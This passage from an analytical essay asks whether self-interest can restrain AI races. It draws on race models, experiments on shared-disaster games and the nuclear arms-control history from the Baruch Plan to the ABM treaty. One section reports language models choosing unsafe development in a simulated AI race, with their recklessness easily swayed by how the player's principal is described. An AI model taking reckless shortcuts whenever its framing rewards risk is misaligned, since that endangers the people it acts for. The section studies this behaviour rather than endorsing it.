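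In a further version of the model, each company thinks its rival might be irrational and never stop. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Being able to check on a rival does not always help, because a company that can do so soon is tempted to skip an agreed stopping date and wait for proof that the rival has stopped. In one example with a very high hazard, each company gives its rival about an 8% chance of being rational. They could stop together if news about the rival took longer than about 2.3 years on average to arrive, or stop one after the other if it took less than about seven months. Anywhere in between, they race to disaster. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make matters worse until monitoring improved further.

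### From companies to states

Fudenberg and Koh mention the possible application to the United States and China only briefly in each paper. The mathematics would carry over easily, but the parameter values would be different for a state.

A state that cares about its citizens loses more than future profits in a disaster, so it has more reason to pace. At a hazard of 4%, the companies in the example prefer to race, because racing is worth 11.1 to each and pacing is worth 10. If a disaster also cost each company ten times its current yearly profit, racing would be worth 9.0 and they would prefer to pace. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies would find pacing easier to sustain if they bore some of society's losses. Even with a larger loss, pacing would still require trust.

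Rivalry between states may also be closer to a contest for position, in which one side's gain is mostly the other's loss. In the model, β would then be almost as large as α. If β were 19% instead of 10%, both states would do better pacing together than racing together at any hazard above 0.5%, but racing would remain an equilibrium at hazards up to 10%. Across that wide range, the states would have a strong common interest in pacing, but mistrust could still lead them to race.

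Secrecy is probably a greater problem for states than for companies. A company has to release its product to earn money from it, so its rivals eventually learn what it has built, but a government could gain military power from a system it never reveals. Companies in the same country can also ask their government to inspect all of them and punish whoever cheats, whereas two rival governments have to arrange inspection between themselves.

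## Laboratory experiments on shared disasters and races

The models assume that each party works out its own interest and acts on it. Economists and psychologists have had volunteers play similar games and paid them according to how they played. In most of these experiments, a group loses its money unless its members pay enough to prevent a disaster, and nobody can gain by racing ahead. In a recent experiment, two players race for a prize, but only the winner can be harmed.

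### Paying to prevent a shared loss

In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues published the game that many later experiments adapt. Students played in groups of six without talking to each other, and each started with €40. In each of ten rounds, a player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept their remaining money; otherwise, they risked losing all of it. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later repeat of the game, reports that money from successful groups paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change.

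Ten groups played at each of three levels of risk. An equal share of the €120 was €20 a player:

| Risk of loss if the fund falls short | Each keeps if all pay €20 | Each expects if nobody pays | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

Players who cared only about their own money had no reason to pay at a 10% risk, and at 50% they could expect to keep the same amount whether or not they paid. The failures in those groups are therefore not evidence against prudence. At 90%, however, paying left each player with five times as much on average as not paying, and half of the groups still failed. The game resembles a stag hunt, but with an added temptation to give nothing, because a player who does so keeps the full €40 if the others make up the difference.

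The timing of the benefit also matters. The Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* describes a later experiment by Milinski's team, in which people cooperated less when the reward for success was delayed by a few weeks, and less still when the benefit went to future generations. One would expect the second result from people who are more prudent than altruistic, but the first shows that their prudence was also rather short-sighted.

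### A danger point that everyone knows

Scott Barrett, whose classification of public goods Grace applied to AI, has studied what happens when nobody knows how much effort will prevent the disaster. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 German students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15.

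It was enough for each of the ten players to buy fifteen chips. Those fifteen cost a player €6, and the group's 150 chips paid each player €7.50. If the other nine bought their share, a player who bought nothing would save €6 but lose the €15 and a little of the income from the chips. A selfish player who trusted the others to buy would therefore buy too.

Barrett and Dannenberg then made the danger less certain. In some groups, a spinning wheel determined the size of the loss after everyone had chosen. In others, it determined the threshold, the number of chips needed to avoid disaster, and in others still, it determined both. In every case, the loss averaged €15 and the threshold averaged 150 chips.

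| Threshold | Loss per player | Average chips bought | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference to cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold severely damaged it by turning a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. With a known threshold, a player who doesn't buy a share of the chips can trigger the full loss for everyone, themselves included. When the threshold can be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip in that range lowers the risk by only one percentage point. The buyer gains €0.15 from the lower risk and €0.05 in income, but the chip costs €1. The ten players together gain €2 from it, so the group should buy all 200 chips, even though each player does better by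 leaving the expensive ones to others.

Before buying chips, players proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, neither of which was binding. When they knew the threshold, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, and both failures happened because one person in the group fell far short. When they did not know the threshold, they pledged more but bought fewer, with the average group pledging about 158 chips and buying about half that. Many players later said they had chosen their proposals to get others to contribute. An ambitious joint declaration is therefore weak evidence that the parties will act on it, unless each also has a selfish reason to do so.

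### How much uncertainty is too much

In a follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, varied how much the players knew about the threshold. If the possible thresholds cover a range of width w, each chip in the range lowers the risk by 1/w. Another €1 chip is then worth buying if

15/w + 0.05 > 1,

which holds as long as w is below about 15.8. Self-interest can therefore sustain cooperation when the range is narrower than that, but not when it is wider. The results changed close to that point:

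| Possible thresholds | Width | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 only | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The top and bottom rows match the 2012 results so closely that they probably come from the same groups. The three rows between them are new and support the theory well.

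This looks bad for restraint on a technology such as AI, because nobody knows how capable a system would have to be to escape control. But when cooperation fails also depends on the size of the loss. By the same formula, a player facing the full range from 100 to 200 should keep buying if the disaster would cost them more than €95 instead of €15. A state that expects ruin may therefore have a selfish reason to hold back even if it has only a vague idea of where the danger begins. That depends on how large the loss is relative to what the state must give up for safety. In a race, this includes the prize, which on Aschenbrenner's view grows along with the danger.

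The students were also more generous than the theory predicts. When the threshold was very uncertain, a purely selfish group should have bought no chips at all. Over a third of the players bought exactly ten, the number available at the cheap price. They each spent €1 to bring the group €5, and mostly stopped when the price rose tenfold. If governments behave similarly, goodwill might secure precautions that involve little sacrifice, but would be a poor basis for an agreement that requires them to give up a large advantage.

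### Warnings that come halfway

Players in those games made a single decision, whereas real negotiators can watch each other for years and may learn more about the danger as they approach it. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested these conditions with 240 people at an Australian university. Their game resembled Milinski's, with six players, $40 each and ten rounds, but players could make pledges before the first and sixth rounds. A group that missed the threshold lost 90% of its remaining money.

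Some groups knew that they needed $120. Others knew only that the threshold was somewhere between $0 and $240. Some of the uncertain groups then received an unexpected message halfway through that narrowed the range. Ten groups played each version:

| What the players knew | Groups that paid at least $120 |
|---|---|
| The threshold is $120 | 90% |
| It is between $0 and $240 | 30% |
| The same, then $84 to $156 from round six | 40% |
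| The same, then $108 to $132 from round six | 70% |

The precise warning seems to have helped, although with so few groups the difference between 30% and 70% could be chance. Contributions clearly rose after the warning arrived. But only two of the ten groups that received it paid the $132 that would have made them completely safe, even though that was $22 a player over the whole game.

The uncertain groups without a warning paid $101 on average. Hurlstone and colleagues calculate that $107 would have been best for the group, and that players who each pursued their own interest would have paid about $11. Players must have paid most of that money for reasons other than prudence, perhaps out of fairness or a hope that others would respond in kind, so the result does not support the claim that self-interest is enough.

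A larger experiment shows that even a known danger point may not secure cooperation if safety is expensive. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell recruited 750 people online, put them in groups of five and gave each person 40 tokens. All 25 groups with a known threshold of 100 tokens reached it, but only 64% of groups with a known threshold of 150 did. At the lower threshold, contributing an equal share left each player with 20 tokens, compared with 4 if nobody contributed. At the higher threshold, an equal share left each player with only 10, so players had less to gain by cooperating and more to lose if someone else failed to contribute.

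Uncertainty about the threshold again reduced cooperation. Only 28% of groups paid 150 tokens when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. The effect was smaller at the lower level, where 80% still paid 100 tokens when the threshold could be anywhere from 50 to 150.

Two other sets of groups started with that lower, uncertain threshold and learned halfway through that it was in fact close to 150. They paid much more from then on, but only 28% of groups in one set and 36% in the other reached 150. They fell short partly because they had paid roughly 60 tokens by the halfway point and the rules let a group pay at most 100 more, so nearly everyone had to give close to the maximum in every remaining round. States that wait for a clear warning before they restrain a technology could face the same problem if the safe options have become few and difficult by then.

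### Unequal players and promises

Inequality can make it harder to agree on who pays. Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues (2011) studied this in groups of six players who knew the threshold. As Hurlstone and colleagues describe the experiment, software made the choices in the first three rounds, taking the maximum from three players and nothing from the other three, which left half the group richer. The players chose for themselves from the fourth round on, but they kept to the same pattern, with the rich giving much less than the poor.

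In another version, players could announce in the fourth and seventh rounds how much they intended to give by the end. These non-binding announcements greatly improved the chance of avoiding disaster. Rich players used them to show that they would make up for what poor players could no longer afford, and the poor players believed them. Even very limited messages may help, according to *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, an experiment with groups of 3, 7 and 11 people.

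Players broke their pledges in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, but pledges helped in Tavoni's because the players knew the threshold. Each of them wanted to pay if the rest would, so a promise gave the others useful information. Non-binding promises are valuable when the parties lack only assurance about each other, but they do little to remove a temptation to cheat. Inequality in these games also differs from a lead in a race, because a rich player can afford to pay more but does not get closer to any prize by refusing.

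### A race for £2

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, added the prize. Their main analysis covers 338 people recruited online. Each player represented a company racing against one other. In every round, both players simultaneously chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and also paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

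A winner's unsafe choices raised the chance of a setback, in which they lost everything. This chance was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen unsafe in half of the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a person's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict unsafe play. Neither prediction came true. From the second round on, players chose the unsafe option 56% of the time at both levels of risk, and their choice of gamble was almost no help in predicting how they raced.

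They added the 10% version after seeing the first results. Players in it chose the unsafe option more often, 64% of the time, which may mean that people gave the risk some weight. But the difference is no longer statistically significant once the analysis allows for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk. The 10% group also played later and came from a different mix of countries. South Africans made up 69% of it, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group.

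The payoffs may explain why a higher maximum had so little effect. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who are always safe earn 59 units each. If one of them chooses unsafe once, that player finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. With a maximum of 90%, one unsafe choice in nine brings a 10% chance of a setback, so the player can expect about 99 units, compared with 103 when the maximum is 60%. In both cases a prudent player has a strong reason to choose unsafe once, so frequent unsafe play does not show that people were reckless or misjudged the danger.

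A rival can remove that reason by also choosing unsafe in the next round. The two then tie, and with a maximum of 90%, the first player can expect only 54 units, less than the 59 from staying safe. But, as in the repeated RAND game, the race may end before the rival can respond.

### What the players responded to

Having found no support for their predictions, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. These results are exploratory: the researchers chose what to test after seeing the data, so the patterns are more likely to be due to chance. The clearest pattern is that a player who had just been safe was more likely to choose unsafe if the rival had just done so, with odds about 1.8 times as high in the fullest analysis. For someone who would otherwise choose unsafe half the time, that means about 65% of the time. In the type of analysis they had registered beforehand, which gives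 each pair its own starting level, the link is about half as strong and narrowly misses statistical significance.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless, the claim in the paper's title, is weaker. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing unsafe by about a quarter. That result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice (p = 0.113). Among players who had just been unsafe against a safe rival, the estimate is reversed, with those further ahead somewhat more likely to be unsafe again. The experiment therefore adds only a little support to the models in which a player who is behind gambles.

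A still greater limitation for the prudence assumption is that only the winner faced the setback, so the experiment tested how people weigh a prize against a private risk and left out shared harm. Making a setback wipe out the loser's earnings too would change little on its own, because the loser in the nine-round example has under 9 units to lose, against a prize of 100. A better test would give both players a large sum at the start and take it from both if the winner had a setback. Theory does not settle what people would then do. They might hold back to protect their own money, or they might decide, as in Tan's suicide region, that if disaster threatens anyway it is better to be in front.

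Researchers have mostly studied this family of games with computer models. For example, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) simulated many such races at once in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* and found less unsafe development when some competitors had far more connections than others. Fernández Domingos and Han built their own computer model, in which players copy whichever strategies earn more. When this copying is strong, the model predicts almost constant unsafe play at maximum risks of 10% and 60% and hardly any at 90%. The volunteers showed no such switch, and the model comes close to their behaviour only if most of the copying is random.

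### Language models in the same race

Language models can also play the game, at much lower cost than people. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) compared seven models with the human volunteers. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 54% for its GPT-5.4-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for its Claude Opus 5. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

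GPT-5.4-nano is close to people on this measure, but it reached its choices differently. A rival's last move was by far the best predictor of a person's next move, but it helped very little in predicting GPT-5.4-nano's. People also differed widely from each other, while most of the models kept to a narrow range of behaviour. Claude Opus 5 reacted to the size of the risk much more sharply than people did, choosing the unsafe option almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%.

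Pham and colleagues told some models that they were playing for an executive with a certain appetite for risk. Changing the executive's description from the most cautious to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among the human players, measured appetite for risk had no detectable effect. Anyone who uses language models to play governments in a simulated crisis could therefore produce restraint or recklessness by how they describe the governments.

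It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Pham and colleagues also repeated the main statistical analysis of the human data and got almost exactly the original numbers. This confirms the earlier calculations but is not an independent replication, because it uses the same players.

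### From volunteers to governments

The sums in these experiments are small. A group in Milinski's game could lose €240 between them, and the winner of the AI race got £2. People may give little thought to a choice worth £2, and some may enjoy winning more than they mind losing the money. A government deciding about a weapon has advisers and months to think, which could make it more careful than a volunteer. But the prize is also larger, so higher stakes could make governments either more or less careful.

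Unlike the volunteers, states can also inspect each other, impose sanctions, attach payments to a treaty and refuse to sign until enough others do. Often only two or three states matter, whereas the games involved ten strangers. A success rate of 50% or 28% in a game therefore cannot be used to estimate how often states will succeed. Hurlstone and colleagues warn that matching the amounts in such games to what countries really face is extremely difficult, even for climate change, which the games were meant to resemble.

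In other ways, the experiments make restraint easier than it is for states. The shared-loss games guarantee three of the five conditions for prudent restraint. All players believe in the danger because the experimenter announces it, all are exposed to it, and each fully controls their own actions. No player has to persuade a sceptical parliament or stop a company from paying less than its share. Half of the groups still fail at a 90% risk, most likely because players lack assurance about what the others will do. States have that problem as well as the ones the games remove.

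Differences between two versions of a game are more likely to carry over to governments than the success rates themselves. Similar students playing for the same money cooperated when the danger point was clear and gave up when it was not, and the change occurred where a calculation of self-interest predicted. A government that calculates more carefully than a student has, if anything, more reason to respond this way. Scientists might therefore help an agreement more by showing where a technology becomes dangerous, if they could, than by refining estimates of how bad the disaster would be, at least among states that already accept that it would be very bad.

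## The nuclear record

Governments have had to make choices like these about nuclear weapons, with whole countries at stake. Memoranda and speeches from the time record much of what they decided and why. But some of the best-known stories come from memoirs and interviews decades later, when the people telling them knew how things had turned out.

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

*The Decision to Risk the Future* (Kuznick, 2007) retells one such story from a memoir by the physicist Arthur Compton, who directed atomic research at the University of Chicago during the war. Compton was on holiday in Michigan in the summer of 1942 when J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon lead the design of the bomb, arrived with urgent news. Oppenheimer's group had calculated that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. If the blast made nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, the energy released could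 heat the surrounding air, and the reaction might spread across the whole Earth.

Compton wrote in his 1956 memoir that Nazi rule would have been better than a risk of ending humanity. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported from an interview with him that he would have stopped the project if the chance of this had been above about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who checked the calculation in 1942, later denied that there had been any chance, because hot air loses energy by radiation faster than fusion can supply it. The documentary evidence is a Los Alamos report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote in 1946, a year after the first test. It reaches the same conclusion as Bethe but recommends further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

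The people who went ahead would have died with everyone else, and they took the danger seriously enough to check it. But self-interest gives people little reason to avoid a small risk. At the current official US value of a statistical life, avoiding a three-in-a-million chance of death is worth $43 to one person. Across the 2.3 billion people then alive, the same chance means 6,900 expected deaths, and hardly any of those people knew the question existed.

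### Who would disarm first?

In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to find a way to limit atomic energy to peaceful uses. Only the United States had the bomb, though the previous August Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build one.

The American proposal began as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which a panel led by Oppenheimer drafted for the State Department. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) explain in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that the panel thought inspections would not be enough if states kept their own uranium mines and plants for making bomb-grade material. It wanted an international authority to own the uranium and run every dangerous plant. Anyone else caught running one would plainly be breaking the rules, so inspectors would not have to guess intentions. The authority would also spread its plants across several countries so that no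 state would start far ahead if the agreement collapsed.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as the American delegate, presented a tougher version on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a draft treaty. The two plans put the steps in opposite orders:

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First | The authority surveys the world's uranium and takes control of dangerous plants; states agree on punishments that no great power can veto | States promise not to make or use atomic weapons, and destroy existing ones within three months |
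| Later | The United States stops making bombs, disposes of those it has and hands over its know-how | States pass their own laws against violations; Security Council committees oversee the treaty, and the veto remains |
| Who takes the early risk | The Soviet Union, which reveals its resources while its rival still has bombs | The United States, which disarms before anyone can check on its rival |

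Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, pointed out that his own government's plan required the Soviet Union to give up its two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium deposits, before the United States decided whether to continue. The Soviet plan was no easier for the United States to accept, since it would have taken away the weapon that many American officials relied on to defend Europe after sending most of their troops home.

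Neither side could easily have fixed this by changing the order. In the repeated RAND game, a pact survives if a rival can react before a cheater wins, and in *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch (1946) also worried about having enough time to react. Another country might need several years to build a bomb from nothing. Once the authority had built plants around the world, a state that seized one might need only twelve months, or less if it had prepared in secret. Spreading the plants across countries would therefore have made the parties more equal but shortened the warning time.

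Baruch proposed swift punishment that no country could veto. Critics replied that the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war whatever the Security Council decided. In *R. Gordon Arneson Oral History Interview* (Johnson, 1989), Arneson, who had worked for the American delegation, said that Baruch telephoned in the early 1960s to admit that a critic of the veto clause had been right. Arneson thought the clause was a mistake but doubted that it changed the result.

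Inspection was harder. The American ambassador in Moscow, Smith (1946), cabled that Gromyko's plan served to obscure "the basic issue, which is inspection". In August, according to a press report headed *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko called the importance of inspection greatly exaggerated. The Soviet government had a selfish reason for secrecy, because inspectors who located its plants would also be locating targets for an attack. Several American generals, and at one point even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, favoured attacking before the Soviet Union had a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States that the Soviet Union would not have seen as a threat to its existence.

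Soviet archives show that the Soviet Union shifted its position somewhat later that year. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed adding permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council, and Stalin approved on 9 November. Molotov worried by then that the Soviet position looked weak without them, so the change may have been meant for the public. At the end of December the commission backed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

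### Why fear was not enough

Baruch had told the commission that "terror is not enough to inhibit the use of the atomic bomb". Terror also failed to prevent a race to build more bombs. Many Americans expected any future great war to destroy cities and kill millions, which is why such a radical plan got as far as it did. Their government, however, did not yet feel exposed. In 1944 two of its science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned that others could catch up within four years. But Leslie Groves, the general who had run the bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. Zaidi and Dafoe write that most officials looked no more than a decade ahead and were confident that the United States would keep its lead.

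Stalin seems to have feared being without the bomb more than the bomb itself. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up building it. This is a recollection, but the crash programme of August 1945 supports it.

Control was the only one of the five conditions that clearly held, since both governments ran their own bomb programmes. Belief in the danger was real but patchy. The Americans expected to be safe for years, both sides put winning first, and neither could get the assurance it wanted. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. They think a fair exchange might have been easier to find if the two sides had been equally strong in both conventional and nuclear arms. The number of atomic weapons rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

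### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. American officials then had to decide whether to develop a hydrogen bomb, which they called the "Super" and expected to be 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima.

The General Advisory Committee (1949), the government's scientific advisers on atomic weapons, met at the end of October, chaired by Oppenheimer. They thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years, but all eight members present opposed making that effort. They were not arguing for disarmament, because they wanted more atomic bombs instead, including smaller ones for the battlefield.

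Six of the eight wanted the United States to renounce the Super whatever the Soviet Union did. Their reasons were partly altruistic, since they thought it might become a weapon of genocide and worried about the fallout from even a few large ones. They also appealed to American interests, arguing that if the Soviet Union used the Super, the United States could reply about as effectively with its existing stock of atomic bombs. In terms of the four games, they were claiming that a country left behind would lose little. If both sides believed that and also saw little to gain by going first, the game would be harmony, and each could hold back without a treaty.

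In a separate opinion, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" but wanted the United States to renounce it only if the Soviet Union did the same. They proposed that the president invite all nations to pledge not to develop it. They thought a violation would probably be detected even without inspectors, because a country would have to explode a bomb to be sure its design worked, and instruments could detect the explosion from far away. The United States could then retaliate with its atomic bombs. This proposal was close to Gauthier's visible pact, since countries could verify compliance largely by watching for tests.

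The five members of the Atomic Energy Commission split three to two, with the majority advising against building the hydrogen bomb for the time being. Their memorandum, *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (Lilienthal 1949), doubted that the weapon would greatly increase the area the United States could destroy by 1956. It also noted that an enemy could deliver a very large bomb by ship, which might leave America more vulnerable than Russia. Henry Smyth, in the majority, argued that a decision to wait would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. Gordon Dean, who dissented, objected that publicly renouncing the bomb would hand the Soviet Union a potential monopoly. He wanted to approach Moscow secretly first and build the weapon if that failed.

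The armed forces cared most about being left behind. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) wrote in November that it "would be intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not. Two days later, Lewis Strauss, the other commissioner in the minority, told Truman that it was unwise to unilaterally give up any weapon an enemy could be expected to acquire (Strauss 1949, *Letter to President Harry S Truman*).

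On 31 January 1950, Truman ordered the commission to find out whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible. In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman 1950), he justified the order to the public by citing his responsibility to defend the country against any aggressor and the continued lack of a satisfactory plan for international control. Although the order sounded limited, the advisers had warned that if only a test could settle whether the bomb worked, finding out would mean building one.

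Nobody tried the Fermi and Rabi bargain, and according to an essay in The New York Review of Books, neither government ever raised the matter with the other. Arneson, who took part in the State Department's discussions, told Johnson in 1989 that officials there had all felt they had no real choice, because the Russians would certainly build the weapon if the Americans did not. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to build the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. Both men were speaking in hindsight, but Sakharov had worked on the other side and had little reason to defend Truman. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, however, the weapons physicist Herbert York judged the advisers' opposition basically correct.

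Sakharov's account weakens the case for unilaterally renouncing the hydrogen bomb more than the case for a pledge backed by a threat. A Soviet test would have ended the pledge, and the United States could then have started its own programme while relying on its larger stock of atomic bombs. The commission thought development would take at least three years, and the Joint Chiefs thought the country could not bear being behind for that long. The US government believed in the danger and controlled the weapons laboratories, but it feared losing more, and it did not seek assurance that the Soviet Union would also hold back. The United States tested a thermonuclear device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union followed in 1953.

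### Banning the tests that everyone could detect

The agreements that restrained nuclear weapons came after the race had produced large arsenals. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. By then the two largest powers had carried out more than 400 tests in the air.

People had learned about the dangers of nuclear testing from its fallout. An American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 was more than twice as powerful as its designers expected, and it contaminated Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Scientists later found radioactive strontium from tests in milk and children's teeth, including in the countries that ran the tests. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 then brought Kennedy and Khrushchev close to a war that neither wanted.

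The scope of the ban depended on what each side could verify. Each could detect explosions in the air from outside the other's territory, as Fermi and Rabi had expected. Underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes. The United States wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet soil and the Soviet Union offered three, so they left underground tests out of the treaty. That also made the treaty easier to comply with. Both countries went on to carry out more tests than before, all of them underground.

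All five conditions held, largely because the treaty required so little. The weaker parties received cleaner air but no technology or guarantees, and the ban on open-air tests made it harder for states without the bomb to get it. Most signed anyway. France and China, which still wanted to catch up, refused. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. Even so, Arneson remembered the ban as the first nuclear agreement that made any difference.

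### Paying states not to build the bomb

In the early 1960s President Kennedy warned that many more countries could have nuclear weapons within a decade. The United States and the Soviet Union, though rivals, both wanted to prevent this. By the end of 1966 they had agreed on the core of a Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would bar states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them while letting the five that had them keep them.

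The other states wanted something in return, and Stafford and Trager describe how, from 1967, the superpowers added promises to protect and share civilian nuclear technology, such as reactors and the knowledge to run them. The General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968. Non-nuclear states accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament but set no date.

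Stafford and Trager model such a bargain and show why offering the laggard technology can work better than offering it money. As long as the laggard stays out of the race, the leader shares one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the deal, both race from then on.

If the leader paid in cash instead, its lead would grow until the laggard was too far behind to threaten it, and the leader could then stop paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it would start racing just before that point. The leader can foresee that too, so it would stop paying even earlier. This reasoning repeats, so the deal can collapse at the start. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough that its threat to race remains credible. It also saves the laggard the cost of research, and both sides avoid the accidents that research would have caused.

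The size of the lead still matters. In one of their examples with a high cost of losing, the choices are:

| Laggard's distance behind | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | Shares | Races |
| 2 discoveries | Shares | Holds back |
| 3 or more | Stops sharing | Holds back |

The bargain fails if the laggard is so close that it would rather try to win, or if the leader is so far ahead that it sees no reason to pay. If losing becomes only a quarter as harmful, the bargain fails whatever the gap, because the leader has too little to fear from a race. Higher stakes can therefore make this kind of bargain easier, whereas in most of the race models a larger prize makes restraint harder.

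Stafford and Trager think the treaty fits this pattern. American intelligence had judged in 1958 that several countries could build a bomb within a decade, which gave the superpowers a reason to offer compensation, while most other states were far enough behind to accept it. India and Israel, which were among the closest, never signed, though hostile neighbours also gave them a reason not to. The treaty fits loosely in one respect, since the leaders already had the weapon and gave up none of their own, so only the weaker states accepted restraint.

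About 40 countries are able to build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. It is hard to say how much of this restraint the technology bargain explains. The historian Dane Swango denies that the United States meant the treaty as a trade, and American allies also had a promise of protection as a reason not to build weapons. Some studies find that help with civilian nuclear technology makes a country more likely to seek the bomb, which is a difficulty for a bargain built on such help. One of them also finds that joining the treaty makes this less likely. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, most major suppliers began to require membership in non-proliferation agreements, which made their help more clearly conditional.

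Prudence explains the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty fairly well. Many non-nuclear states stood to gain only modestly from nuclear weapons, and inspections gave them some assurance that their neighbours weren't building them. But a state that gives up weapons also needs other states to keep the promises they made in return. In the 1990s, Ukraine handed over the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil in exchange for assurances about its borders from states including Russia, which later invaded.

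### Agreeing to remain vulnerable

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit defences against ballistic missiles to two sites each, and in 1974 they cut the limit to one. Such defences can be dangerous. A state might be tempted to strike first if it could shoot down most of the missiles its enemy had left after the attack, and its rival would build more missiles to make sure that some got through.

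By the time the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972, engineers had learned that adding warheads to a missile was cheaper than stopping them, so an attacker could overwhelm a defence. The Soviet Union had also nearly caught up in long-range missiles, which produced the rough equality that had been missing in 1946. Satellites could see large radars and launch sites, so neither country had to admit inspectors, and the treaty forbade interfering with those satellites.

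The prize for winning the race had also shrunk. Stafford and Trager point out that once a country can largely destroy its enemy even after being attacked, it doesn't need more destructive power. Zaidi and Dafoe see no comparable plateau in the value of AI. With a small prize, mutual exposure and good verification, all five conditions held. The Soviet Union, which was behind in defensive technology, gained a limit on the American system and recognition as an equal. Britain, France and China gained without giving up anything, because their small arsenals could still get through the limited defenses.

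The treaty did not limit the number of warheads per missile, and both arsenals kept growing. Prudence sustained the treaty for thirty years, but in 2002 the United States withdrew because it had become more worried about missiles from smaller states and no longer saw the treaty as being in its interest.

### The end of the limits

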